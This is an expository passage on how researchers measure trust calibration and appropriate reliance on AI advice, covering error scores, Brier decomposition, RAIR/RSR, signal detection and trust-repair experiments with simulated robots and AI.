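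Averaging signed errors can hide serious mistakes. If a system is 60% reliable, and half of a group estimates its reliability at 90% and the other half at 30%, the average signed error is zero, although every person is wrong by 30 points. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the absolute errors, which gives 30 points for this group. But the result would also be 30 points if everyone had answered 90%, so a study needs to report both scores or show the individual answers.

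A change in trust, in measured reliability, or in both can also make the error smaller. In CRiDiT, an observer adjusted the chatbot's score whenever the chatbot made or corrected a mistake. The gap between trust and this score narrowed after all six corrections made while users were overtrusting, but in three of those cases the user's trust had gone up. The gap narrowed in those three because the procedure automatically raised the chatbot's score after a correction. Reporting trust and reliability separately would show which had changed.

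Measuring trust and reliability at different times can also create errors. During one legal task, the observer arranged for a flawed answer and lowered the chatbot's score to 0.49 before the user had seen it. The software recorded overtrust of 0.38, which fell to 0.16 once the user had read and rated the answer. The same error would occur in a repair experiment that compared an estimate from before a failure with a success rate that already included the failure.

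### The slope of trust on reliability

Signed and absolute error show how far a user is from the truth about one system. They don't show whether the user would notice if the system got better or worse. Lee and See call this resolution, and researchers can measure it as a slope:

slope = difference in estimates ÷ difference in reliability

If a user estimates 75% for a system that is right 60% of the time and 85% for one that is right 90% of the time, the slope is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The user can tell which system is better but estimates the difference at only a third of its actual size. A slope of 1 means estimates change as much as reliability does, and 0 means they don't change with it. With more than two levels of reliability, researchers can fit a straight line through the estimates and use its slope.

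The slope should accompany the error scores because it doesn't detect constant bias. Someone who always rates robots 15 points too high still has a perfect slope of 1. A group slope of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it might mean that everyone's ratings reflected half of the difference in reliability, or that half of the people's ratings reflected all of it and the rest reflected none.

An ordinary questionnaire is of some use for measuring a slope, unlike for the error scores. If people give a more reliable system higher ratings, they have noticed the difference, even though nobody knows how many points the ratings should rise. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) required each study in their survey to measure trust, define or vary the system's ability, and connect the two, for example by checking whether people trusted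 a more reliable system more. They found over 1,000 papers and included 96. They conclude that even in these, the way researchers measured calibration often limited what the results could show.

The melanoma study shows why it is risky to infer resolution from error scores. Ventura and colleagues gave participants one of five sets of cases, and the AI's predictions were better in some sets than in others. The set they saw explained 6% to 7% of the variation in their slider ratings, but 31% to 33% of the variation in the distance between those ratings and the benchmarks. These distances would differ between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings, because most of the benchmarks differed. The larger figure is therefore not enough to show that participants noticed differences in quality, although Ventura and colleagues take it as a sign that they did. The 6% to 7% figure better indicates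 how much people responded to what they saw.

Lee and See add a third idea, specificity. Functional specificity means a person's trust distinguishes between the parts or functions of a system. Temporal specificity means it changes as the system's ability changes over time. Researchers can measure both without a new formula by calculating errors and slopes separately for each function or period. They have to ask about each one, because a single question about overall trust can't show that someone trusts a robot's map but doubts its camera.

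### Scoring confidence in individual answers

A more detailed method is to ask users before each case how likely the system is to be right. Suppose a scouting robot is right 90% of the time in open country and 30% of the time in woodland, and half of its reports come from each, so its overall reliability is 60%. One user says 60% for every report, and another says 90% in open country and 30% in woodland. Both are right on average, but the second user knows much better when to believe the robot.

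Machine-learning researchers use expected calibration error to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its success rate, and the same calculation works for a user's confidence in a model. It sorts cases into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = average of |confidence in a group − success rate in that group|

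Suppose a user states 90% confidence in each of 50 reports, 40 of which turn out to be right, and 60% confidence in each of another 50, 35 of which are right. The user's average confidence and the overall success rate are both 75%, so the signed error is zero. But the user was 10 points overconfident in the first group and 10 points underconfident in the second, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

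Both users have an expected calibration error of zero for the scouting robot, so the measure can't distinguish the user who knows about the woodland from the one who doesn't.

The Brier score can. It is the average squared difference between the user's confidence and what happened, counting a correct report as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. For the user who always says 60%, the squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 when a report is correct and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 when it is wrong. Since 60% of the reports are correct, the user's score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The other user scores 0.09 in open country and 0.21 in woodland, for an average of 0.15.

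Splitting the score into three parts shows where the improvement comes from:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution term + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and the success rate in each group. Statisticians usually call this term "reliability", but here that word means the system's success rate. The resolution term is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall success rate, so it grows when a user's answers separate the system's successes from its failures. The uncertainty term depends only on the system's reliability, *r*. It equals *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the scouting robot.

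Both users have a calibration term of zero. The first doesn't separate the cases, so the resolution term is also zero and the score is 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second separates reports that are right 90% of the time from those that are right 30% of the time. Each rate is 0.3 away from the overall rate of 0.6, so the resolution term is 0.3² = 0.09 and the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15.

The table adds two users. One thinks the robot is more reliable on the terrain where it is less reliable. The other, like the user in the apology example, thinks the robot is right 88% of the time.

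| User's confidence | Signed error | Expected calibration error | Resolution term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% in open country, 30% in woodland | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 30% in open country, 90% in woodland | 0 | 60 points | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 88% for every report | +28 points | 28 points | 0 | 0.32 |

The user in the third row dangerously trusts the robot most where it fails most, yet has a signed error of zero. This user also has the same resolution term as the well-informed one, because that term measures how well the ratings separate reliable cases from unreliable ones, regardless of which get the higher ratings. The mistake does show up in the calibration error and the full Brier score, and it would also show up in the slope, which would be −1 here and +1 for the well-informed user.

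The Brier score also rewards users for reporting their confidence honestly. If a user reports confidence *c* in a system whose reliability is *r*, the expected score is (*c* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). The user can change only the first term, which is smallest when *c* equals *r*. Researchers can therefore pay participants according to their Brier scores without encouraging them to exaggerate their confidence.

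These scores need more data than most repair experiments collect. Fifteen cases divided into five groups leave only three per group. If a perfectly calibrated user says 80% for three cases, the success rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so that group will show an error of at least 13 points. Combining everyone's answers gives larger groups but lets people's errors cancel again. If two people both say 80%, and the system is right every time for one and 60% of the time for the other, the combined group looks perfectly calibrated. Calculating a score for each person over many cases is safer, although stopping to rate every case may make people more careful.

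Brier scores are also hard to compare when the system's reliability changes. If a user always gives a 75% chance that the system is right, and it is right 60% of the time, the Brier score is 0.26. If engineers improve the system to 90%, the score falls to 0.11, although the user's estimate hasn't changed and is still 15 points from the system's actual accuracy. The improvement comes entirely from the uncertainty term. An experiment in which the system gets better after the apology should therefore report the calibration and resolution terms separately.

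None of these scores reflects how serious a mistake's consequences would be. Being 20 points too confident in the scouting robot counts the same as being 20 points too doubtful, although overconfidence may lead to an ambush and doubt to a detour. The scores also don't measure what the user does. Someone who correctly gives the robot a 30% chance of being right in woodland may follow its advice there anyway.

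## Measuring whether people follow the right advice

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

### Deciding twice

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. The 85% in the maze experiment is an agreement rate, and it includes any turn that participants would have taken without the robot. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) examined over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Clinicians and AI agreed up to 81% of the time, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely. Clinicians reading MRI scans strongly tended to stick with their first judgement, which limited how much the AI could help them.

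In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants judged whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Their first answer shows what they would have decided without the AI.

If the first answer and the advice agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Someone who was wrong can switch to the right advice or reject it, which is under-reliance. Someone who was right can keep their answer or switch to the wrong advice, which is over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues turn these outcomes into two rates:

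relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

An invented example shows why a repair experiment needs both. An inspection robot helps people judge from photos whether pipes are cracked. After it makes a bad mistake, one person hears an apology and another hears nothing. Each then judges 100 pipes. Each person's first answers are right for 50 pipes, and the robot is right for 60.

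| First answer and advice | Pipes | Right in the end, no repair | Right in the end, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Person wrong, robot right | 30 | 15 | 27 |
| Person right, robot wrong | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 61 | 61 |

Without repair, the person follows the robot in 19 of the 50 disagreements (38%), rightly in 15 and wrongly in 4. With repair, the person follows it in 43 (86%), rightly in 27 and wrongly in 16. The apology raises RAIR from 50% to 90% and lowers RSR from 80% to 20%. It leads to 12 more right answers where the robot is right and 12 fewer where it is wrong, so total accuracy stays the same. A researcher who measured only accuracy would therefore conclude that the apology did nothing, while one who measured only compliance would call it a great success.

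Asking people to decide twice may make them look more stubborn than they would be in ordinary use, because they may be slower to give up an answer once they have committed to it. A no-repair condition helps because both groups commit to a first answer in the same way.

### The same case under different definitions

Researchers disagree about which cases count as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes three views. Under the traditional view, only the advice and the final answer matter. The appropriateness view underlies RAIR and RSR. The dominance view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to measure AI's influence on people's judgement, whether good or bad. The table gives each view's labels for the six kinds of case in the pipe example.

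| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
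| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

The last row matters most for the results. If a person thinks a cracked pipe is sound and the robot agrees, the mistake traditionally counts as over-reliance, although the person would have made it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out. That is reasonable for measuring whether advice changed a decision, but it misses the possible harm of a second opinion stopping someone from checking a doubtful pipe again.

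The over-reliance rate depends greatly on how it is defined. Without repair, the person ends up agreeing with 24 of the robot's 40 wrong answers, so the traditional rate is 60%. If we count only the 20 cases where the person was right at first, the rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides the same 4 cases by all 50 disagreements, which gives 8%. With repair, the three rates are 90%, 80% and 32%. All three rise, but a reader who compared the 60% from one study with the 32% from another would conclude that the apology had reduced over-reliance.

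The dominance labels can also confuse readers. "Beneficial over-reliance" means rightly switching to the AI's answer, whereas over-reliance elsewhere in this field means a mistake.

Cabitza and colleagues summarise the harmful and helpful sides of dominance with two odds ratios. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the formulas, where *N* is the total number of cases:

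automation bias = [wrong switches ÷ (*N* − wrong switches)] × [(*N* − right answers kept) ÷ right answers kept]

detrimental algorithmic aversion = [wrong answers kept ÷ (*N* − wrong answers kept)] × [(*N* − right switches) ÷ right switches]

Both formulas count only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. An automation bias above 1 means that people gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than they resisted it. An aversion score below 1 means that people accepted right advice more often than they refused it. In the pipe example, automation bias without the apology is (4 ÷ 96) × (84 ÷ 16) = 0.22. The apology raises it to 4.6 and lowers aversion from 1.0 to 0.08. These ratios lead to the same conclusion as RAIR and RSR but are harder to read. They also depend on *N*, which includes cases where the person and the AI agreed. Leaving out the 50 agreements would raise automation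 bias with repair from 4.6 to 5.4 without any change in people's behavior.

RAIR and RSR are better for most repair experiments, if researchers report both and the number of cases behind each. The traditional rates are still useful where asking for a first answer would be unnatural, as with a navigation app in a moving car.

### What recent studies measured

Raees and Papangelis's April 2026 review covers 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, most of them published since 2023. Ten use the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

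| Measure | Studies using it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |
| Switch rate (share of disagreements in which people adopt the AI's answer) | 8 |
| Accuracy in disagreements only | 5 |

Over-reliance appears in five more studies than under-reliance. Any intervention that makes people ignore the AI would look like an improvement in an experiment that measures only over-reliance, and almost any apology would look like one if the experiment measured only under-reliance.

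Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide before and after seeing the advice, so this two-step procedure is now standard. But most calculated their measures from one-off interactions. Raees and Papangelis describe reliance over time as under-explored, especially where the system's performance also changes, though they don't count the studies that followed it.

Trust repair researchers need to make this kind of measurement over time, because a single RAIR for a whole session would mix decisions made before the failure, after it and after the repair message. Calculating it separately for each stage takes many more decisions. Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. Participants' first answers were right about 55% of the time, so each person would have had roughly four chances to keep a right answer against wrong advice. Dividing those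 among three stages would leave one or two per stage, too few to assess an individual.

The samples are also narrow. Twenty of the 22 studies used crowd workers or other laypeople, and seven simulated the AI. Simulation is less of a drawback for repair research because it lets researchers decide when the system fails.

### Sensitivity and bias

RAIR and RSR can both change because people become more willing to follow advice of any quality, or because they become better or worse at recognising good advice. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In this theory, each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how sound it is, and the person follows any advice that seems sound enough. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice.

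Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice make, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the person can't tell them apart. Bias, written *c*, describes how sound advice must seem before the person follows it. A positive value means a tendency to reject advice, and a negative value a tendency to accept it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both from the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice when they disagree with it. In the terms used here, those rates are RAIR and 1 − RSR:

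*d′* = *z*(RAIR) − *z*(1 − RSR)

*c* = −½ [*z*(RAIR) + *z*(1 − RSR)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 50% | 20% | 0 − (−0.84) = 0.84 | +0.42 |
| With repair | 90% | 80% | 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 | −1.06 |

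The apology made a reluctant user very willing to follow the robot's advice and nearly halved the user's ability to tell good advice from bad. Accuracy stayed the same because the robot is right more often than the user, so following it more often gained about as much accuracy as the poorer judgement lost.

The fall in sensitivity is uncertain because it depends on only two pipes. If the apology had changed only the user's willingness, someone who followed 80% of wrong advice would have followed about 95% of right advice, or 29 of the 30 cases instead of 27. The standard error of the fall is about 0.6, which is larger than the fall, so an experiment would need many participants to establish a change of this size.

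Sensitivity can change the interpretation of a published result. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. The researchers took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But an RSR of 72% means that participants followed wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they followed right advice. They could hardly tell the two apart and mostly kept their first answers. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39% while RSR barely changed, at 69%. That raises sensitivity from about 0.04 to 0.23, a small improvement if the averages are representative.

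Berger and colleagues found the same reluctance on a larger scale when they combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a sensitivity of about 0.43, nearly the same as for the person who heard the apology, but a bias of +0.63, which is in the opposite direction. A message that makes people more willing to follow advice could therefore help many of them.

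Equal accuracy can hide a change in bias in real experiments too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with a "hypothesis-driven" design. People were about equally accurate with either, but recommendations led them to decide with less evidence, and expertise did not prevent this.

### Why reliance should not simply match reliability

If people can't tell a 60% reliable robot's good advice from its bad advice, following it 60% of the time gives fewer right answers than always following it, because they have to choose at random when to follow it. In the 50 disagreements about pipes, this gives 18 right answers from accepting right advice and 8 from rejecting wrong advice. With the 30 pipes where the person and the robot were both right from the start, the total is 56. Following the robot every time gives 60, and never following it gives 50.

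Schemmer and colleagues state the general rule that people who cannot detect the AI's errors should always follow it when it is more accurate than they are, and never when it is less accurate. So the user who trusted an 80% reliable system and followed eight of its ten pieces of advice at random would have done better to follow all ten. On yes-or-no questions, the user would have made two mistakes instead of an average of 3.2. Trust and reliance do not conflict here, because a person can correctly believe that a system is right 60% of the time and still have good reason to follow it every time.

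People who can partly recognise good advice should be more selective. The table applies the signal detection model to the pipe example, using the best possible bias for each level of sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Best share of disagreements in which to follow the robot | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| 0.44, as with repair | 83% | 61% |
| 0.84, as without repair | 70% | 64% |
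| Perfect | 60% | 80% |

Following the robot in 60% of disagreements is best only for somebody who always knows when it is right. The person who heard no apology followed it in 38%, well below their best rate of 70%, and could have gained three percentage points by trusting it more. The person who heard the apology followed it in 86%, close to their best rate, and could improve only by judging the advice better. A good repair message would have raised the first person's reliance to about 70% without weakening their judgement.

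Matching reliance to reliability does not guarantee reasonable accuracy. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) had people decide on 12 loan applications with an AI that was right about eight. Someone who followed the AI eight times would have a reliance rate of 66.7%, equal to the AI's reliability, but could get as many as 12 decisions right or as few as four. They would get all 12 right if they followed only the correct recommendations, and four right if they followed all four wrong recommendations and only four correct ones.

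One of Berger and colleagues' datasets comes close to the case where people should always follow the advice. An AI detected fake hotel reviews with 87% accuracy, while people working alone reached 51%, barely better than chance. People followed too little of the AI's advice, and Berger and colleagues calculate that simply following more of it would have improved the participants' results considerably.

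However, always following the advice has a drawback that researchers won't see in a single session. A person who stops checking a system may not notice when it gets worse, and may lose the skill needed to check it. After a failure, when nobody knows whether the fault is gone, occasional checking can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy by a few points.

### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

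Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) express the usual ideal that people should follow advice if and only if it is correct. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this standard mixes two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the AI is may correct the overall amount, but recognising its mistakes takes information about individual cases.

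The usual standard also relies on hindsight. Suppose the robot is right about 80% of clear photos, and an unsure person follows it on one it gets wrong. The usual standard counts this as over-reliance, even though the decision was sensible given what the person knew. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information to choose between the person's first answer and the AI's. In their framework, over-reliance means following the AI in a larger share of disagreements than this decision-maker would.

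They calculate four scores:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it.
- The benchmark is the score of the ideal decision-maker, who can choose case by case.
- The restricted benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but picks the best cases in which to do so.
- The actual score is what the real person achieved.

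The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted benchmark and the actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most anyone could gain from combining the person's answers with the AI's.

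For the pipes, the baseline is 60, the score from always following the robot. The benchmark is 80 if the photos contain enough information to show every time who is right, because both the person and the robot were wrong in the other 20 cases. The person who heard no apology followed the robot 19 times. If the robot had been right all 19 times, they would have scored 30 + 19 + 20 = 69. They scored 61, so they lost 11 points by following the robot too rarely and 8 by following it in the wrong cases.

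Perfect information is unrealistic, so suppose the only clue is the quality of the photo. Of the 50 disagreements, 30 involve clear photos and 20 involve blurred ones. The robot is right about 24 of the clear photos but only 6 of the blurred ones. The ideal decision-maker would follow the robot on clear photos and ignore it on blurred ones, scoring 30 + 24 + 14 = 68.

| Information available | Message | Benchmark | Restricted benchmark | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
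|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | None | 80 | 69 | 61 | 11 | 8 |
| Perfect | Apology | 80 | 67 | 61 | 13 | 6 |
| Photo quality only | None | 68 | 61.4 | 61 | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Photo quality only | Apology | 68 | 62.8 | 61 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

The losses here are numbers of pipes, before dividing by the possible gain of 20 or 8. If photo quality is the only clue, the apology slightly reduces the reliance loss and increases the discrimination loss, which fits the fall in sensitivity. With perfect information, the discrimination loss goes down even though sensitivity fell, because someone who follows nearly all advice has few choices left to get wrong. Someone who follows all of it has no discrimination loss. The discrimination loss therefore can't replace sensitivity as a measure, and its size depends on what researchers assume people could have known. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating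 upper and lower limits for the benchmark.

Guo and colleagues also applied the framework to published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people had relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so reducing overall reliance would hardly have helped.

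In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was far more accurate than they were. The benchmark was barely above the baseline, because even an ideal decision-maker could gain little from people's own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. A repair experiment with such a system would have the same weakness, because any message that increased compliance would improve accuracy, even if people judged the advice badly.

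A bare apology gives people no clue about which advice to follow, so it can reduce the reliance loss but has no obvious way to reduce the discrimination loss. A true explanation, such as "I often misread blurred photos", could reduce both. To test this, researchers need an experiment in which the robot's mistakes follow a pattern that people could learn.

### When some mistakes cost more

All these scores count every mistake equally. In the pipe example, replacing a sound pipe wastes some money, whereas missing a cracked one may cause a flood. Suppose that a missed crack costs 10 units and an unnecessary replacement costs 1. The best policy for somebody who can't judge individual pieces of advice then follows from a simple rule. They should follow the advice if

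chance that the advice is right > cost of wrongly following ÷ (cost of wrongly following + cost of wrongly rejecting)

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%, so people should follow a robot that is right in 60% of disagreements. With unequal costs, the threshold depends on what the robot recommends. If it says a pipe is intact and the person suspects a crack, wrongly following it costs 10 and wrongly rejecting it costs 1. The person should follow it only if its chance of being right is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. If the robot reports a crack and the person sees none, the costs are reversed and the threshold is about 9%. So if the robot is right in 60% of both kinds of disagreement, people who disagree with it should accept its crack reports and reject its all-clears.

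The table shows the loss from mistakes in the 50 disagreements if all of them are of one kind. RAIR and RSR are the same as before.

| | Robot says sound, person says cracked | Robot says cracked, person says sound |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 55 | 154 |
| With repair | 163 | 46 |
| Always follow the robot | 200 | 20 |
| Never follow the robot | 30 | 300 |

The apology triples the losses from mistakes when the robot gives false reassurance and cuts them by 70% when the robot gives warnings, although it changes behaviour in exactly the same way in both cases. People miss a crack whether they follow a false all-clear or reject a true warning, so over-reliance isn't always the more dangerous error. Guo and colleagues' framework can include these losses because it scores each decision by its payoff, which can differ between mistakes.

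Higher stakes do not necessarily make people more careful. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports no significant difference in RAIR or RSR between higher and lower stakes, though people facing higher stakes tended to accept more wrong advice. People who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. They had become more sceptical, which helps when the robot gives a false all-clear but is harmful when its warning is true. Researchers therefore need to calculate RAIR and RSR separately for warnings and all-clears, and to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake before they see the results.

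## Experiments that test whether trust returns

Nearly all the studies in Esterwood and Robert's 2022 review measured trust, but their results conflict on whether repair strategies restore it. The table counts the studies with clear results on whether a strategy worked.

| Strategy | Restored trust | Did not restore trust | Damaged trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
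| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In other studies, apologies worked better straight after the failure than later, and explanations worked less well after severe failures. Esterwood and Robert suspect that severity explains some of the disagreement between studies, because those in which repair did not work may have staged worse failures.

Counting how many studies found an effect is a poor way to detect a small one, though. Suppose a message raises trust by a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call small. An experiment with 30 people in each group would detect this only about one time in eight. Detecting it four times in five would take almost 400 per group. A handful of small studies would therefore produce mixed results even if the message had the same effect in all of them.

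A meta-analysis avoids this problem by combining the studies' numbers. Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis covers 22 studies and 3,763 participants. These cannot be the same 22 studies as in the review, because the meta-analysis required a no-repair condition, which some of the reviewed studies, such as the tablet game, lacked. Hindi (2025) reports in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* that repair strategies raised trust by a statistically significant but small amount compared with no repair. Apologies and explanations did best, although explanations have the worst record in the table above. Esterwood told Hindi that the effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and that the field needs to change direction.

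A small effect could be disappointing or appropriate, depending on whether the robots had become more reliable. A message that carries no evidence about a robot's reliability should not change a well-calibrated person's estimate of that reliability. If the robots apologised without improving, the small effect means that people mostly ignored the apologies and were right to do so. If the robots had become reliable again, people may have trusted them too little. An average over all the studies cannot distinguish these cases.

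Esterwood's stated aims in *Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* are to find out which strategies are likely to be effective for which users and contexts, and eventually to build a theory of trust repair. Testing whether people's trust matched the robot's reliability was not one of them. Researchers can learn whether an apology changes people's attitudes without measuring the robot's reliability, and they need that measurement only when somebody recommends the apology because it "works".

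### Five groups, one level of accuracy

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared four repair messages with no message while keeping the AI's accuracy the same for everyone. They recruited 300 people online to classify pictures with a simulated AI. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a dog. Others showed obscure animals, such as a markhor (a wild goat), or invented shapes with names like "Pyrangle". The AI labelled each picture, and participants judged whether the label was right. They received no feedback, so they could catch the AI's mistakes only on familiar pictures.

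The experiment had three phases of ten pictures each. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% again in the third. (The paper also describes a single mistake in each of the first and third phases, which would make the accuracy 90%.) After each phase, participants filled in a 12-item trust questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7.

Before the third phase, four of the five groups each read a different message from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that the model behind its decisions had been updated. The researchers added a six-second pause after the update message to make it more believable. The fifth group read nothing. Each group had 30 people in each task.

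Average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals during the bad phase. The next table shows how each message affected trust at the end of the third phase, compared with no message. The figures are calculated from the group differences that Pareek and colleagues report, which are adjusted for participants' earlier trust and their general attitude to automation.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
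|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The model update had by far the largest effect, raising average trust above its first-phase level. Since individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the effect was more than three times the size researchers would call small. A promise made no difference. One participant gave a sound reason for ignoring a machine's promise: "just because it said it would do better didn't mean that it would".

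The evidence for the apology is weaker than Pareek and colleagues suggest. They call it effective, but the significant difference they report is between the apology and the denial, which seems to have made matters worse. The apology's advantage over no message is less than twice its standard error of about 0.18 in each task. Still, the apology did better in both tasks, so it may well have a real but modest effect.

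### Which group had the right amount of trust?

Every group used an equally accurate AI, so groups that trusted it to different degrees cannot all have been right about it. If the AI is right 80% of the time, and one group expects it to be right 70% of the time and another expects 85%, their signed errors are −10 and +5 percentage points. At most two groups with different expectations can have the same absolute error, and only if one is as far above 80% as the other is below it.

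The trust questionnaire cannot identify the best-calibrated group. The table assumes, for illustration, that one point on the questionnaire corresponds to 20 percentage points of expected accuracy. It applies this rate to the results for shapes, starting from two different guesses about the accuracy the no-repair group expected.

| Group | Expectation, low guess | Signed error | Expectation, high guess | Signed error |
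|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 61% | −19 | 75% | −5 |
| No repair | 66% | −14 | 80% | 0 |
| Apology | 72% | −8 | 86% | +6 |
| Model update | 80% | 0 | 94% | +14 |

If the low guess is right, the model update repaired trust perfectly and every other group undertrusted the AI. If the high guess is right, people who read nothing trusted the AI exactly the right amount, and the model update made people overtrust the AI by 14 points. Both guesses fit the questionnaire results equally well. Asking participants how many of the next ten pictures the AI would get right would have shown which guess was correct.

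Trust in the first and third phases can be compared without converting the scale. The AI was equally accurate in both phases, yet people who read about the update trusted it more in the third. On average, they must have trusted it too little at the start or too much at the end. People might reasonably expect an updated AI to be better than the original, but this one was not. The rise above the starting level is therefore a reason for doubt, although the paper presents it as the strategy's greatest success. The rise is also a difference between averages, and the reported significance tests compare the messages with each other, not with the starting level.

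The group told about the update and the group told nothing could both have been responding sensibly to what they knew, so it would be unfair to conclude that the message tricked people. The AI got eight, then two, then eight answers in ten correct. The hospital robot in the earlier Bayesian example had the same record, and the right level of trust in it depended on whether the user believed the report of a fix. In the experiment, only the group told about the update had a reason to disregard the bad phase. The update was fictional, but the AI did perform better afterwards.

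Participants' decisions also suggest that more trust could have helped them. They judged the AI's answers about unfamiliar pictures correctly only about half the time. If the AI was as accurate on those pictures as it was overall, someone who accepted every answer would have been right 60% of the time, and someone who accepted every answer in the good phases and rejected every answer in the bad one would have been right 80% of the time. So participants must have rejected many correct answers.

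The odds that participants would accept the AI's answer about an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times higher if it had just been right about a familiar one, which they could check for themselves. Pareek and colleagues point out that judging the AI this way is a good rule only if it is about equally accurate on both kinds of picture. An AI that identifies dogs accurately, for example, may be unable to identify wild goats.

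The experiment recorded whether participants accepted each answer, but the paper doesn't compare acceptance rates between the repair groups. So although the update message raised trust ratings, we don't know whether people who read it accepted more correct answers in the last phase, more wrong ones, or both.

### The missing condition

Every group in the third phase used an AI that had improved, so the design can show what a message adds to an improvement but not what it does without one. Researchers would need two more groups that kept using an AI that was right 20% of the time, with one group reading about the update first and the other reading nothing.

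| | AI improves to 80% | AI stays at 20% |
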